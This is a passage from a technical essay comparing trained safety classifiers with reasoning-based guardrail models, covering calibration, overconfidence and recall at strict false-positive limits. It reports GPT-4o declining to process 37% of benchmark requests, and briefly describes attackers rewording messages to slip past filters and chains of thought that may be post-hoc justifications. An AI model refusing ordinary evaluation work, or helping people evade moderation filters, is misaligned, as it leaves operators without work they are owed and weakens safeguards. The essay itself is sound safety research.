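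The probes separated real from fake reviews with an AUC of about 0.96 to 0.98, and the word-frequency classifier reached about 0.96. The finished models' own answers ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.73. The most useful single cue was first-person pronouns, which were more common in the fake reviews, but the finished models did not use it. They treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no connection with the truth.

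The models' activations thus contained the information, but their answers didn't reflect it. Similarly, Einhorn's pathologists recorded features that predicted survival but gave overall ratings that didn't. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests that change one cue at a time while holding the others fixed. A model's ability to identify a cue doesn't guarantee that the cue will affect its judgment to the same degree.

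One reason for caution about the hotel result is that the probes had learned from labelled reviews and the answering models had not, so the gap partly reflects training. Another is that the models answered in one word, so we can't tell whether a chain of thought would have made them use the neglected cue. Larger models may also do better. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models which German chat messages an AI had written and ranked the messages by the models' confidence ratings. Across five versions of the prompt, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini, worse than guessing, but between 0.69 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 14% of its own messages AI-written, because a model can rank cases fairly well and still decide badly if its threshold is in the wrong place.

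### Feedback

A regression learns its weights from known outcomes, but professionals rarely get to learn this way. An admissions committee, for example, never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. Experts may also help cause the outcomes they do see. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip poorly, serves it less attentively, and then gets a poor tip.

Better feedback helps people only up to a point. Goldberg's judges still trailed his rule after practicing on thousands of profiles with answers. The people who valued ellipses saw the right answer after every trial and became very good, reaching a correlation of 0.84. The task had only three cues and no element of luck, but the equal-weights formula still did better, reaching 0.97 on the same ellipses.

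A prompted model gets less feedback than either group. Its parameters stay the same from one message to the next, so it can keep making the same mistake until someone retrains it or rewrites the policy. It received feedback during its original training, but mostly on other tasks and never on the rules that a particular forum or bank has just written.

A modest number of labels can change a model's answers considerably. Laubrock fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 conversations and gave some copies another 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The added examples improved the model's answers on unseen newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But they made its ranking of informal chat messages worse than chance, because features that suggest an AI author in a news article can suggest a human one in a chat. Probes trained on newspaper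 articles made the same mistake on chats. Feedback corrects the weights for the kind of content the labels cover, but it can make answers about other content worse.

Prompted models suffer from a lack of feedback, whether or not they reason. GuardReasoner is a reasoning model that has also learned from labels. If feedback fully explained why formulas beat experts, a model like this should do as well as a classifier trained on the same labels.

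### Overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions, and are often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Overconfident experts abandon formulas too often. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they relied less on a simple rule that was right 70% of the time.

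If an overconfident model inflates all its scores alike, the ranking of messages stays the same, and the operator can correct for the error by moving the threshold. Overconfidence harms a safety filter when the model is equally certain about right and wrong verdicts. Suppose a filter gives its highest possible score to 60% of harmful messages and also to 2% of harmless ones. Any threshold that blocks something will block at least that 2%. An operator who may block only 1% of harmless messages can't use the filter, so its recall at that limit is zero. With a limit of 5%, the same filter would catch at least 60% of harmful messages.

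Language models show the same pattern as people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In one set, they guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. For within one year, they estimated 34%, and the true figure was about 10%. For within 20 years, they estimated 81%, and the true figure was 92%.

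On this task, the stated confidence of models marketed as reasoning models correlated 0.94 with their true chance of success, against 0.48 for ordinary chat models. But the two groups differ in more than reasoning, and some of the chat models were older or smaller. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration across 15 models. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which used problems with several correct solutions, longer chains of thought made models more cautious as the problems got harder.

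Other experiments vary the amount of reasoning within one model and find the opposite. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident scientific panels had been in their published statements. Its estimates for climate statements were 6 percentage points too high without reasoning and 21 points too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. For statements about cancer hazards, the error grew from 16 points to 36. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. Between low and high reasoning effort, calibration error rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini but by only 2 for Claude. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence grew faster than accuracy in small models on trick questions, but warns against generalising from this result.

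Reasoning may improve calibration when its steps can expose a mistake and harm it when they can only add arguments for the first guess, which would reconcile these results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of this harm. As OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned about a date it didn't know, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 without any new information. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models were also up to 26% more confident in an answer when they had written it than when the same answer came from a user.

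Deciding whether a message is harmful often resembles the cases without a checkable step, as does guessing an author's age. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), five of six leading models stated confidence in their age guesses that was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong.

When experimenters take scores from the probabilities of the verdict words, the written reasoning creates another problem. If the chain of thought ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the model will almost certainly write C next, even if it raised doubts earlier. Michael and colleagues ran into this and concluded that the reasoning biases the probabilities. The scores bunch near 0 and 1, which makes a strict threshold unusable. A trained classifier can be overconfident too, but its score doesn't depend on a conclusion it has already written.

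### Is the result built into the test?

All four reasons concern flaws in the judge. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that formulas would win even without those flaws, almost by definition, because of how researchers measure performance.

Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them go on to reoffend. A method that uses only the files must give all 100 the same prediction *p*. Under the Brier score, a common penalty, each prediction costs the squared distance between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for a prisoner who reoffends and 0 for one who doesn't. If *q* is the share who reoffend, the average penalty is

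*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

No prediction can reduce the last term, and the first term disappears when *p* equals *q*, so the best prediction for everyone in the group is 0.30, the group's own rate of reoffending. The same reasoning works for every other group of identical files, and under other scoring rules the best prediction still depends only on the group's rate. An actuarial table lists these rates. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people agree to judge predictions by their average score, the choice of score determines the best procedure.

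The argument depends on several conditions. The set of possible outcomes must be small. The data must be machine-readable, and both sides must get the same data. The score must be an average over many cases, so that an exceptional insight into one person counts no more than any other correct answer. The future must also resemble the past, because the table contains old rates. Recht warns that it often doesn't, and that formulas become less accurate when nobody updates them.

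A typical moderation benchmark meets all of these conditions. The verdict is either harmful or harmless, both filters receive the same digital text, the result is an average, and the test messages usually resemble the training messages. Live traffic resembles the training messages much less reliably.

Even on a benchmark, Recht's argument is weaker for text than for prison files. Few messages are identical, so most groups would contain a single message, and a table of past rates would have no entry for a new one. A classifier has to generalise from similar messages, and it can rely on the wrong similarities. A reasoning model also turns a text into a verdict, so the argument doesn't rule it out as the best available procedure. The argument supports fitting predictions to observed rates, which is a reason to prefer trained models to prompted ones but has no direct bearing on whether the model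 should reason.

### How far the analogy holds

In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out that a computer can automate clinical judgment without becoming actuarial. If a programmer writes down an expert's habits of interpretation and has a machine apply them, the machine will be consistent, but nobody has checked the habits against outcomes, as the actuarial method requires. A prompted reasoning model fits this description well, so it belongs with the human experts even though it is a computer program. It weighs the features of a message by habits it absorbed from human writing, and nobody has fitted those weights to labels under the policy in question.

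This classification is imperfect because *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts any computer program with exactly reproducible output as a mechanical method, even if it is not actuarial. By that standard, a reasoning model that always picks the most likely token would belong with the formulas. The pooled studies therefore support the analogy only to the extent that the formulas won because they were based on outcome data, and the success of equal weights suggests that consistency alone explains much of their advantage.

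The formulas have changed even more. Goldberg's rule added and subtracted five numbers, whereas a modern encoder is pretrained on a great deal of text before it is trained on any labels. Dawes stressed that linear formulas work well when each cue points the same way regardless of the other cues, but the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. "Kill" is alarming next to a person's name and harmless next to the name of a computer process. An encoder can learn such combinations, so the classifier can now use some of the knowledge that C measures, which used to be available only to the human judge.

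A linear probe is closer to the older arrangement. Its weighted sum is as simple as Goldberg's, but a large language model processes the text and supplies the cues. Dawes recommended this division of labour, in which a skilled observer codes the facts and a formula combines them. A probe and a prompted model can therefore start from the same internal representation of a message and differ only in how they turn it into a verdict.

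Reoffending is an observable outcome, but a message counts as harmful in a dataset because annotators labeled it that way. A classifier trained on those labels learns the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, and scores higher on the test for reproducing them. A reasoning model loses points when it follows the written policy more faithfully than the annotators did. Kaufmann and Wittmann found a smaller gain for models of judges when the correct answer was itself someone's opinion (0.03, against 0.08 for objective outcomes), but only four of their tasks were of this kind. The comparison also concerns models of judges rather than formulas trained on the opinions, so it is little help in determining which effect is larger in moderation.

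Finally, the people whom a filter judges can adapt to it. Attackers try one wording after another until a message gets through, whereas patients don't adjust their MMPI answers to defeat a rule they have never heard of. Attackers therefore deliberately break the condition that the future resembles the past, and they do so where the classifier is weakest. They can also write text that misleads a reasoning model, so this difference doesn't automatically favour either side.

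### Where an expert could still win

Dawes, Faust and Meehl allowed that an expert might beat a formula in three kinds of case. One is a judgment based on a well-founded theory. For example, an engineer can work out that a new bridge will fail under a certain load even if no bridge of that design has ever collapsed. Psychology had few theories that strong, but a moderation policy can play a similar role. If the policy defines what it forbids precisely enough, a reader can deduce whether it forbids a kind of message that no one has labelled.

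Another is the broken-leg case, named after an example of Meehl's. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the researcher learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that its prediction no longer applies. A moderation example would be a forum that forbids posting a private person's home address. A cheerful invitation to a surprise party breaks this rule if it includes the guest of honour's address, even though nothing else about it resembles the abusive posts in the training data.

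Most supposed broken legs are less clear. Grove and Meehl explain that the original example works because both the fact and its consequence are almost certain. An expert who sets a formula aside because a prisoner seems remorseful can't be sure of the remorse or its effect. Grove and Meehl also point out that experts and formulas are equally accurate when they agree, so if experts were usually right when the two disagree, experts would be more accurate overall. The trials show that they aren't. Grove and Meehl concede that many disagreements come from inconsistency and poor weighting, and that these could hide a smaller number of sound exceptions. They knew of no study that had separated the sound exceptions from the errors.

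The remaining exception is a complex pattern among the cues, where the meaning of one cue depends on several others. A list of household chemicals, a question about temperature and a remark about a neighbour may each be harmless but together suggest a plan. Recognising such patterns would raise C. This exception favoured human experts over five-term sums more than it favours reasoning models over encoders, because an encoder can learn many of these patterns if the training data contain enough examples.

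### Six predictions

Taken together, the reasons and the exceptions lead to six predictions that experiments on safety filters can test.

1. When there are many labelled examples and the rule stays the same, the trained classifier should win. It has the feedback that a prompted model lacks, and enough data to find better weights than a general sense of what matters can provide. The lead should shrink if the reasoning model learns from the same labels.

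2. Reasoning over the same text should add little. A chain of thought brings in no new facts about the message, and the hotel reviews suggest that a model's activations can already contain what a good verdict requires. If training has taught a model how to use that information, switching its reasoning on or off should make only a small difference to overall accuracy.

3. Overconfidence should cost the reasoning model most at strict thresholds. Two filters with similar accuracy or F1 could then have very different recall at 1% false positives, with the reasoning model behind.

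4. A new or changed policy should favour the reasoning model. It can apply the new text at once, while the classifier goes on applying the old rule until someone collects new labels and retrains it.

5. Rare decisive facts and multi-step rules should favour it too. Suppose that a policy forbids questions about lethal doses, exempts veterinary staff, and withdraws the exemption if the animal belongs to someone else. Few training sets would contain enough examples of each combination, but a model that works through the conditions in order needs none.

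6. Free overrides should lower accuracy. If the reasoning model may overrule a good classifier whenever the two disagree, the pair should do worse than the classifier alone, as experts did in the few trials that let them amend a formula's answer. Overrides that require a near-certain fact and a clear rule could still help.

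## Does reasoning before the verdict make a filter more accurate?

The second prediction was that reasoning adds little once training has taught a model to use the text it is given. Developers of reasoning filters expect the opposite, and their published results show large gains. To tell whether the reasoning causes those gains, we need to know what the developers compared their filters with and how the filters learned to reason.

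### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with four public datasets of chatbot conversations that had labels but no explanations. They gave GPT-4o each conversation and its correct labels, and asked for the reasoning steps that lead to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples, averaging 3.6 steps each. The filter therefore learned from reasoning written to support a verdict that GPT-4o had already been given.

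In the first stage of training, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to write the explanation and then the verdict. The second stage concentrates on hard cases. The filter answers each training item several times, with some randomness, and an item counts as hard if some answers are right and others wrong. Liu and colleagues pair a right answer with a wrong one and apply direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred text of a pair. The loss for one pair is

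loss = −α · log σ( β·log(*p*⁺/*q*⁺) − β·log(*p*⁻/*q*⁻) ),

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the filter now gives to the right and the wrong answer, *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ are the probabilities it gave them before this stage, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as probability moves from the wrong answer to the right one. The constant β limits how far the filter drifts from its starting point. The weight α runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for items that the filter got wrong more often.

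Liu and colleagues tested GuardReasoner on 13 benchmarks covering harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. The largest version had an average F1 of 84.09 out of 100, compared with 78.62 for GPT-4o when prompted to reason and 63.25 for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But Meta used different training data, so the lead over Llama Guard 3 is weak evidence that reasoning improves accuracy.

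A better comparison in the same work is a control trained on the four datasets with labels only. With 1 billion parameters, the control scored 74.71 and the filter scored 81.01 after its first stage of training. With 8 billion, the scores were 67.48 and 83.34.

These gaps are not decisive, because the control is so weak that almost any alternative would look good against it. The control gets worse as it gets larger, and also when it is trained on more data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on just one of the four datasets scored 78.89, higher than the same size of model trained on all four. Most of the drop was in recognising refusals, where F1 fell from 87.65 to 56.57 when the other three datasets were added. Perhaps those datasets had missing or inconsistent labels for refusals.

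### Taking out only the reasoning

Na repeated the comparison with a stronger control. The two copies of each model differed only in whether they learned to write the explanation before the verdict. Both trained on the GuardReasoner data for one pass, and Na ran every version three times from different random starting points. The table gives the average F1 on the same 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
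|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT encoder (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference is 0.07 points, well within the variation between runs. The standard deviations were at most 0.4, so with three runs per version, the result is compatible with a true gain from reasoning of up to about 0.8 points, but not with a gain of 6 points.

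Na's verdict-only Llama scored almost 7 points higher than the control Liu and colleagues used for their 1-billion-parameter filter. A difference in scoring methods can't explain the gap, because Na's method gives the released GuardReasoner 1B an F1 of 82.05, close to the 81.75 that Liu and colleagues reported. The reasoning versions in the two studies also perform about equally well, so the studies disagree about the value of reasoning because their controls differ.

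The T5 model lost 7 points when it reasoned. During training, it always continued from a correct explanation, but in use it continues from its own text, where an early mistake can lead to more. Na suspects that this mismatch caused the drop and treats the T5 result as supporting evidence only.

LeanGuard, the ModernBERT encoder, matched or beat the released GuardReasoner 1B on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because ModernBERT is also a newer design with different pretraining. It does show that a small filter without reasoning can match a reasoning filter three times its size.

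The Llama result is less general than it sounds. Na's reasoning version had less training than GuardReasoner, which went through the data three times and then had the hard-case stage. The fully trained GuardReasoner 1B scores 0.63 points higher than Na's verdict-only Llama. A fair comparison would give the verdict-only model the same extra training, which might well erase that lead, since longer training raised the encoder's score from 82.90 to 83.37. Na also did not train a verdict-only version of the 3-billion-parameter model. Na's claim that the finding holds at that size is based on GuardReasoner 3B, at 82.50, not beating the encoder.

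Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation, but this probably overstates the difference because the formula counts each generated token as a full reading of the message. In practice, serving software stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so each new token takes far less arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues found that, on one graphics processor, GuardReasoner 1B wrote about 13 times as many tokens as their 1-billion-parameter control (254 against 19) but took only about three times as long per message (26.6 milliseconds against 8.4). These averages are low because the processor can handle many messages at once, and a single user may wait much longer. Sai, Wen and Chen measured 4.4 seconds per message for GuardReasoner 8B in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), against 36 milliseconds in the original study,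 probably because they processed fewer messages together.

### Does the reasoning only justify the verdict?

Na attributes the Llama result to the filter deciding first and then writing a justification. This is plausible because GuardReasoner learned to reason from explanations that GPT-4o wrote after the verdict was decided.

The mathematical part of the argument is that the filter generates its chain of thought from the message alone, so the chain can't contain any information about the correct label that the message lacks. Na acknowledges that the chain can still be useful. The product of 37 and 48 follows from the two numbers, but most people get it right more often if they write down the intermediate steps.

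Reasoning can correct a filter's error only on messages where it changes the verdict the filter would have given from the message alone. To estimate the share of such messages, Na had the filter write several chains of reasoning for the same message and took a majority vote. The final verdict changed on 5.08% of messages.

This experiment compares verdicts after reasoning only with each other, not with *v*₀. Suppose a filter's first verdict is wrong on 30 of 100 messages, and its reasoning reliably corrects 25 of them. Every new chain would reach the same corrected verdict, so resampling would give an estimate of ε near zero, when the true value would be 25%. We would expect stable verdicts from useless reasoning and also from very good reasoning.

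The same ambiguity applies to *GuardReasoner*'s successors for images. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) resampled the reasoning chains of a filter that handles both text and images, five times per item, and found that only 2.5% of the verdicts on text changed. The paper argues that if the chain were responsible for the verdict, changing the chain should change the verdict. But resampling from the same model is a mild change. Inserting a false step or cutting the chain off halfway would be a stronger test.

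Na's second piece of evidence is a linear probe, fitted to the filter's activations just before the verdict and then applied to activations from early and midway through the chain. The probe's average confidence that the message was harmful was about 0.67 at both the start and the end of the chain. This suggests that the filter has information about the verdict before it has written much. However, the average can stay flat while confidence rises for some messages and falls for others, and the messages that matter here are those where reasoning changes the verdict. A probe also shows only that information is present. On Laubrock's hotel reviews, models had the information in their activations and still gave poor answers.

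Na also found that a single linear projection in the trained encoder, not the reasoning filter, separates harmful from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.926, and concludes that the task has no step-by-step structure for reasoning to exploit. But the encoder's training could explain this separation. A linear layer produces the encoder's verdict, so training pushes the encoder to make the two classes linearly separable. An AUC of 0.926 also means that the projection ranks the harmless message as more harmful in about 7 of every 100 pairs of harmful and harmless messages, and reasoning might help with some of those.

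Other experiments show that reasoning can change many verdicts. Chegini and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, without extra training, to classify messages with and without reasoning. When it answered directly, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new false alarms, so for this model, at least, the verdict was not settled before the reasoning began.

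Na's same-base comparison therefore supports the claim that any corrections a small trained filter makes by reasoning are about offset by the mistakes it introduces. The evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim that reasoning *only* justifies the verdict. An operator choosing a filter doesn't need to settle that question, but anyone who wants to use the written reasoning to audit decisions does, because a justification composed after the fact may leave out the real reason for a verdict.

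### Why Apple's researchers found a gain

Chegini and colleagues, most of them at Apple, concluded that reasoning generally raises accuracy, which seems to contradict Na. Their figures for models without extra training help explain the difference. The table gives accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and the AUC, both averaged over nine safety benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with reasoning | AUC, direct answer | AUC, with reasoning |
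|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 0.801 | 0.733 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 0.876 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 0.885 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 0.879 | 0.882 |

Reasoning raises accuracy in four of the five rows, but AUC falls clearly in three and hardly changes in the other two. The smallest model has the largest gain in accuracy and the largest loss in AUC. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user messages, this model classified only 45% of items correctly when it answered directly, despite an AUC of 0.91. It ranked the messages well, but its cutoff between harmful and harmless was in the wrong place. With reasoning, its accuracy rose to 75% and its AUC fell to 0.83.

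Much of the accuracy gained from reasoning first comes from a better-placed threshold, not from an improved ability to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. An operator with a few hundred labelled messages could adjust the threshold directly and skip the reasoning.

Llama 8B moved in the other direction, becoming more lenient when it reasoned. It raised a net 642 fewer false alarms, but its overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points. If those counts cover the same nine benchmarks, which contain about 14,500 items, it must also have missed roughly 970 more harmful items.

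Chegini and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 8B on the GuardReasoner data. This filter classified 80.6% of items correctly with reasoning and about 76.9% without. The two studies removed the reasoning in different ways, which may explain why this gap of almost 4 points appears to conflict with Na's result. Na trained a separate model to answer directly, while Chegini and colleagues trained one model, always with explanations, and then made it skip them. Fine-tuning had lowered this model's accuracy on direct answers by 3.1 points, so the comparison partly measures how poorly a filter performs when it must answer in a way it wasn't trained to.

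It is more telling to compare the fine-tuned filter with the original model. The original, answering directly, was right on 80.0% of the items. Fine-tuning on more than 120,000 explained examples and then reasoning through every message brought this to 80.6%. (At strict false positive limits, the fine-tuned filter did much better without its reasoning.)

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. A prompted model's threshold for flagging content is often badly placed, and reasoning can make it better or worse. A model trained on labels has already learned a threshold from them, so reasoning has less room to improve it.

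### Reasoning in other classification tasks

If this account is right, the effect of reasoning on prompted models should vary widely between models, even on the same task. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests this outside safety, using nine models and five classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, judging whether a film review is positive, and detecting irony or sarcasm in tweets. None of the models had been trained on the tasks. The simplest reasoning method was to add an instruction to think step by step.

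On the sarcasm task, reasoning helped one open model and hurt another of about the same size. Qwen3 8B's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, rose from 32 to 53, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 62 to 52. When Qwen answered directly, it was right only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers. It was probably giving one answer far too often, a bias that reasoning reduced.

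Guo and colleagues report that large models typically gain 1 to 3 points from reasoning, counting both single chains of step-by-step reasoning and votes among several chains. For a single chain, their figures for five large models on five tasks average a gain of only about half a point. Most of that comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which improved by 3.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 1.4 points worse, and GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, fell by an average of 0.2 points.

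More elaborate methods did not help reliably. For example, tree-of-thought, in which the model explores several branches of reasoning and keeps the most promising, lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score on news topics from 81 to 65. Much longer reasoning chains raised GPT-5.2's scores by an average of 1.7 points, with the largest gain on sarcasm. Sarcasm depends on what a writer means beyond the literal words, and so does some harmful content, such as a threat phrased as a compliment. But GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on the news and film-review tasks, which may be closer to ordinary moderation.

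Liu and colleagues saw the same unevenness on safety benchmarks. Prompting the models to reason raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 73.72 to 78.62, but GPT-4's only from 79.57 to 79.85. The GPT-4o figures are hard to interpret, though, because the model declined to process 37% of the requests, and Liu and colleagues counted each of these as a verdict of harmful or refused.

### Learning from explanations without writing them

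So far, "reasoning" has covered both learning from explanations during training and writing explanations when the filter is in use. A developer can separate the two. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested both at NVIDIA in *Safety Through Reasoning*, using models larger than Na's.

The researchers had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write explanations for the labels in WildGuardMix, a dataset of labelled conversations. They trained one version of each filter on the labels alone and another to write the explanation before the label. A third version saw half of the examples with explanations and half without. A marker in the prompt indicated whether to write an explanation, so that this version could later run in either mode. The table gives average F1 on standard safety benchmarks.

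| What the filter learned from | How it ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Direct answer | 83.2 | 80.7 |
| Explanations and labels | With reasoning | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Half of each | Direct answer | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Half of each | With reasoning | 84.6 | 83.0 |
| One-sentence explanations and labels | With one sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The first two rows repeat Na's comparison. Reasoning is ahead by 0.9 points for Llama and 2.3 for Gemma. The Llama difference is small enough to be partly chance, because scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 when Sreedhar and colleagues trained reasoning filters on different random samples of 5,000 examples. The Gemma difference is less likely to be chance and is the best evidence against Na's conclusion.

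The middle rows are a cleaner test of the second prediction, because they switch reasoning on and off in a single model trained in both modes. For Llama, reasoning made almost no difference (84.6 against 84.7). Without reasoning, this filter also did better than the one trained only on labels, despite training on half as many label-only examples. Training on explanations seems to have improved the model's verdicts even when it didn't write out its reasoning. For Gemma, the smaller model, reasoning still added 1.4 points.

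Individual benchmarks show the same pattern. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which was not part of the training data, Llama's F1 rose from 72.4 with labels only to 79.3 with reasoning. The filter that had learned both modes scored 79.6 on the same benchmark without reasoning. On the test portion of WildGuardMix itself, reasoning lowered the score for requests by only 0.3 points. Explanations may help mainly by discouraging a filter from relying on peculiarities of one dataset.

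The length of the reasoning made little difference on these benchmarks. One sentence of about 15 tokens worked as well as the full explanations of about 300.

Sai and colleagues went further by gradually removing the written reasoning. Their filter, CoLaGuard, first learns to write explanations from the GuardReasoner data. Training then replaces the first step of each explanation with a "latent" step, in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of choosing a word. Later rounds replace more steps, until the finished filter takes six latent steps and writes only the labels.

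The 8-billion-parameter version scored 83.78, against 83.77 for GuardReasoner 8B, and took 342 milliseconds per message instead of 4,408. A filter therefore doesn't need to write out its reasoning to reach this level of accuracy.

CoLaGuard's results don't settle whether the extra computation is necessary. When Sai and colleagues cut the trained filter's latent steps from six to zero, its score fell by almost 3 points, to 80.92. This drop doesn't establish that silent reasoning improves accuracy, because the filter had learned to rely on those steps. Removing them creates the same problem as making a reasoning filter skip its chain. The study lacks the right control, a model trained on the same data with labels only.

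An operator may still want explanations, for example to answer a user's complaint. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, a filter that also reasons silently but can produce a written version on request, which keeps costs down. In 6 of 9 test settings, LR-Guard was better than its teacher, a reasoning model, at identifying the words that make a prompt unsafe. Its reconstructed reasoning is readable and closely resembles its teacher's, but that doesn't prove the text describes how LR-Guard reached its verdict.

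### Where the evidence runs out

Excluding the T5 model and the weak controls in the original GuardReasoner study, reasoning changes average F1 by at most about 2 points in trained filters with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The second prediction holds up fairly well for these filters, with Gemma as a partial exception.

These filters all learned to reason by imitating explanations from a larger model that had been given the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the filter instead writes its own reasoning, and training rewards the attempts that end in the correct label, so the reasoning has to help, not just sound plausible. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compared Alibaba's filter before and after such training. Before it, explaining first did not consistently improve the verdict and sometimes seemed to interfere with it. The training improved the explain-first mode more than any other part of the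 system.

Sreedhar and colleagues got no overall gain from the same family of methods. Their best attempt improved one benchmark by 1 point but made the others worse, and the overall average fell by 1.1 points. Reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to the choice of rewards and settings, so one failure doesn't rule out the approach. But it does mean that someone else needs to repeat the *YuFeng-XGuard* result, ideally compared against a verdict-only filter that has had the same amount of reinforcement learning.

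The other large gap in the evidence is model size. Leading reasoning models are far bigger than 8 billion parameters and have had much more training in reasoning. Guo and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a short chain of reasoning adds little even for a strong model on ordinary classification, but the model was not trained on the task, and the task was not moderation. A test at that scale would require training two copies of the same very large model, one to reason before answering and one only to answer directly.

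The benefit of reasoning may also depend on the type of content. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the reasoning filter did better overall than a label-only filter, but its whole lead came from two image-only benchmarks. The two filters were built on different models, so the lead may come from better vision rather than reasoning. Nearly all of the text benchmarks test whether a message is harmful under a policy the filter already knows from training. Na expects reasoning to be worthwhile when a policy has several interacting conditions. Sreedhar and colleagues tested policies that were new to the filters and found that the gain from reasoning was larger than on the standard benchmarks for Llama (3.3 points) but smaller for Gemma (0.3 points).

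## What happens to recall when false alarms must be rare?

Reasoning changes a trained filter's average F1 by about 2 points at most. But F1 measures performance at only one threshold, usually the default, where the filter flags any message that looks more likely harmful than not. Few operators could run a filter at that threshold. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama filter that, when it reasoned before answering, classified 80.6% of test items correctly at the default threshold. It caught 76.9% of the harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones. On the imaginary stream of one million messages, it would block 769 harmful messages and about 153,000 harmless ones.

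Operators therefore first decide how many harmless messages they can tolerate blocking, then set the threshold to match and accept the resulting recall. Accuracy and F1 are poor guides to that recall because a filter can score well on both by getting the many clear cases right. Recall at 1% false positives depends on how many harmful messages score higher than 99% of harmless ones. Chegini and colleagues point to a precedent in privacy research, where some attacks that guess whether a record was in a model's training data have high average accuracy but fail to identify a single record when false alarms must be rare.

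### Nine models, with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues tested their fine-tuned filter and eight models without safety training. Five were ordinary language models, which they prompted either to reason first or to answer at once. The other three, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reason by default. To turn this off, they inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model went straight to its answer. In both modes, the score was the probability of the verdict word "Unsafe".

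Four of the nine test sets contain requests to chatbots (ToxicChat, AegisSafetyTest, OpenAI's moderation set and the WildGuardTest requests). The other five contain chatbot responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the WildGuardTest responses). The table gives average recall, with larger test sets counting for more.

| Model | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Same, direct answer | Recall at 5% false positives, with reasoning | Same, direct answer |
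|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 13.8% | 40.0% | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.1% | 31.7% | 40.2% | 59.1% |
| K2-Think | 16.1% | 39.8% | 49.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 22.3% | 39.9% | 54.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 52.8% | 58.0% |
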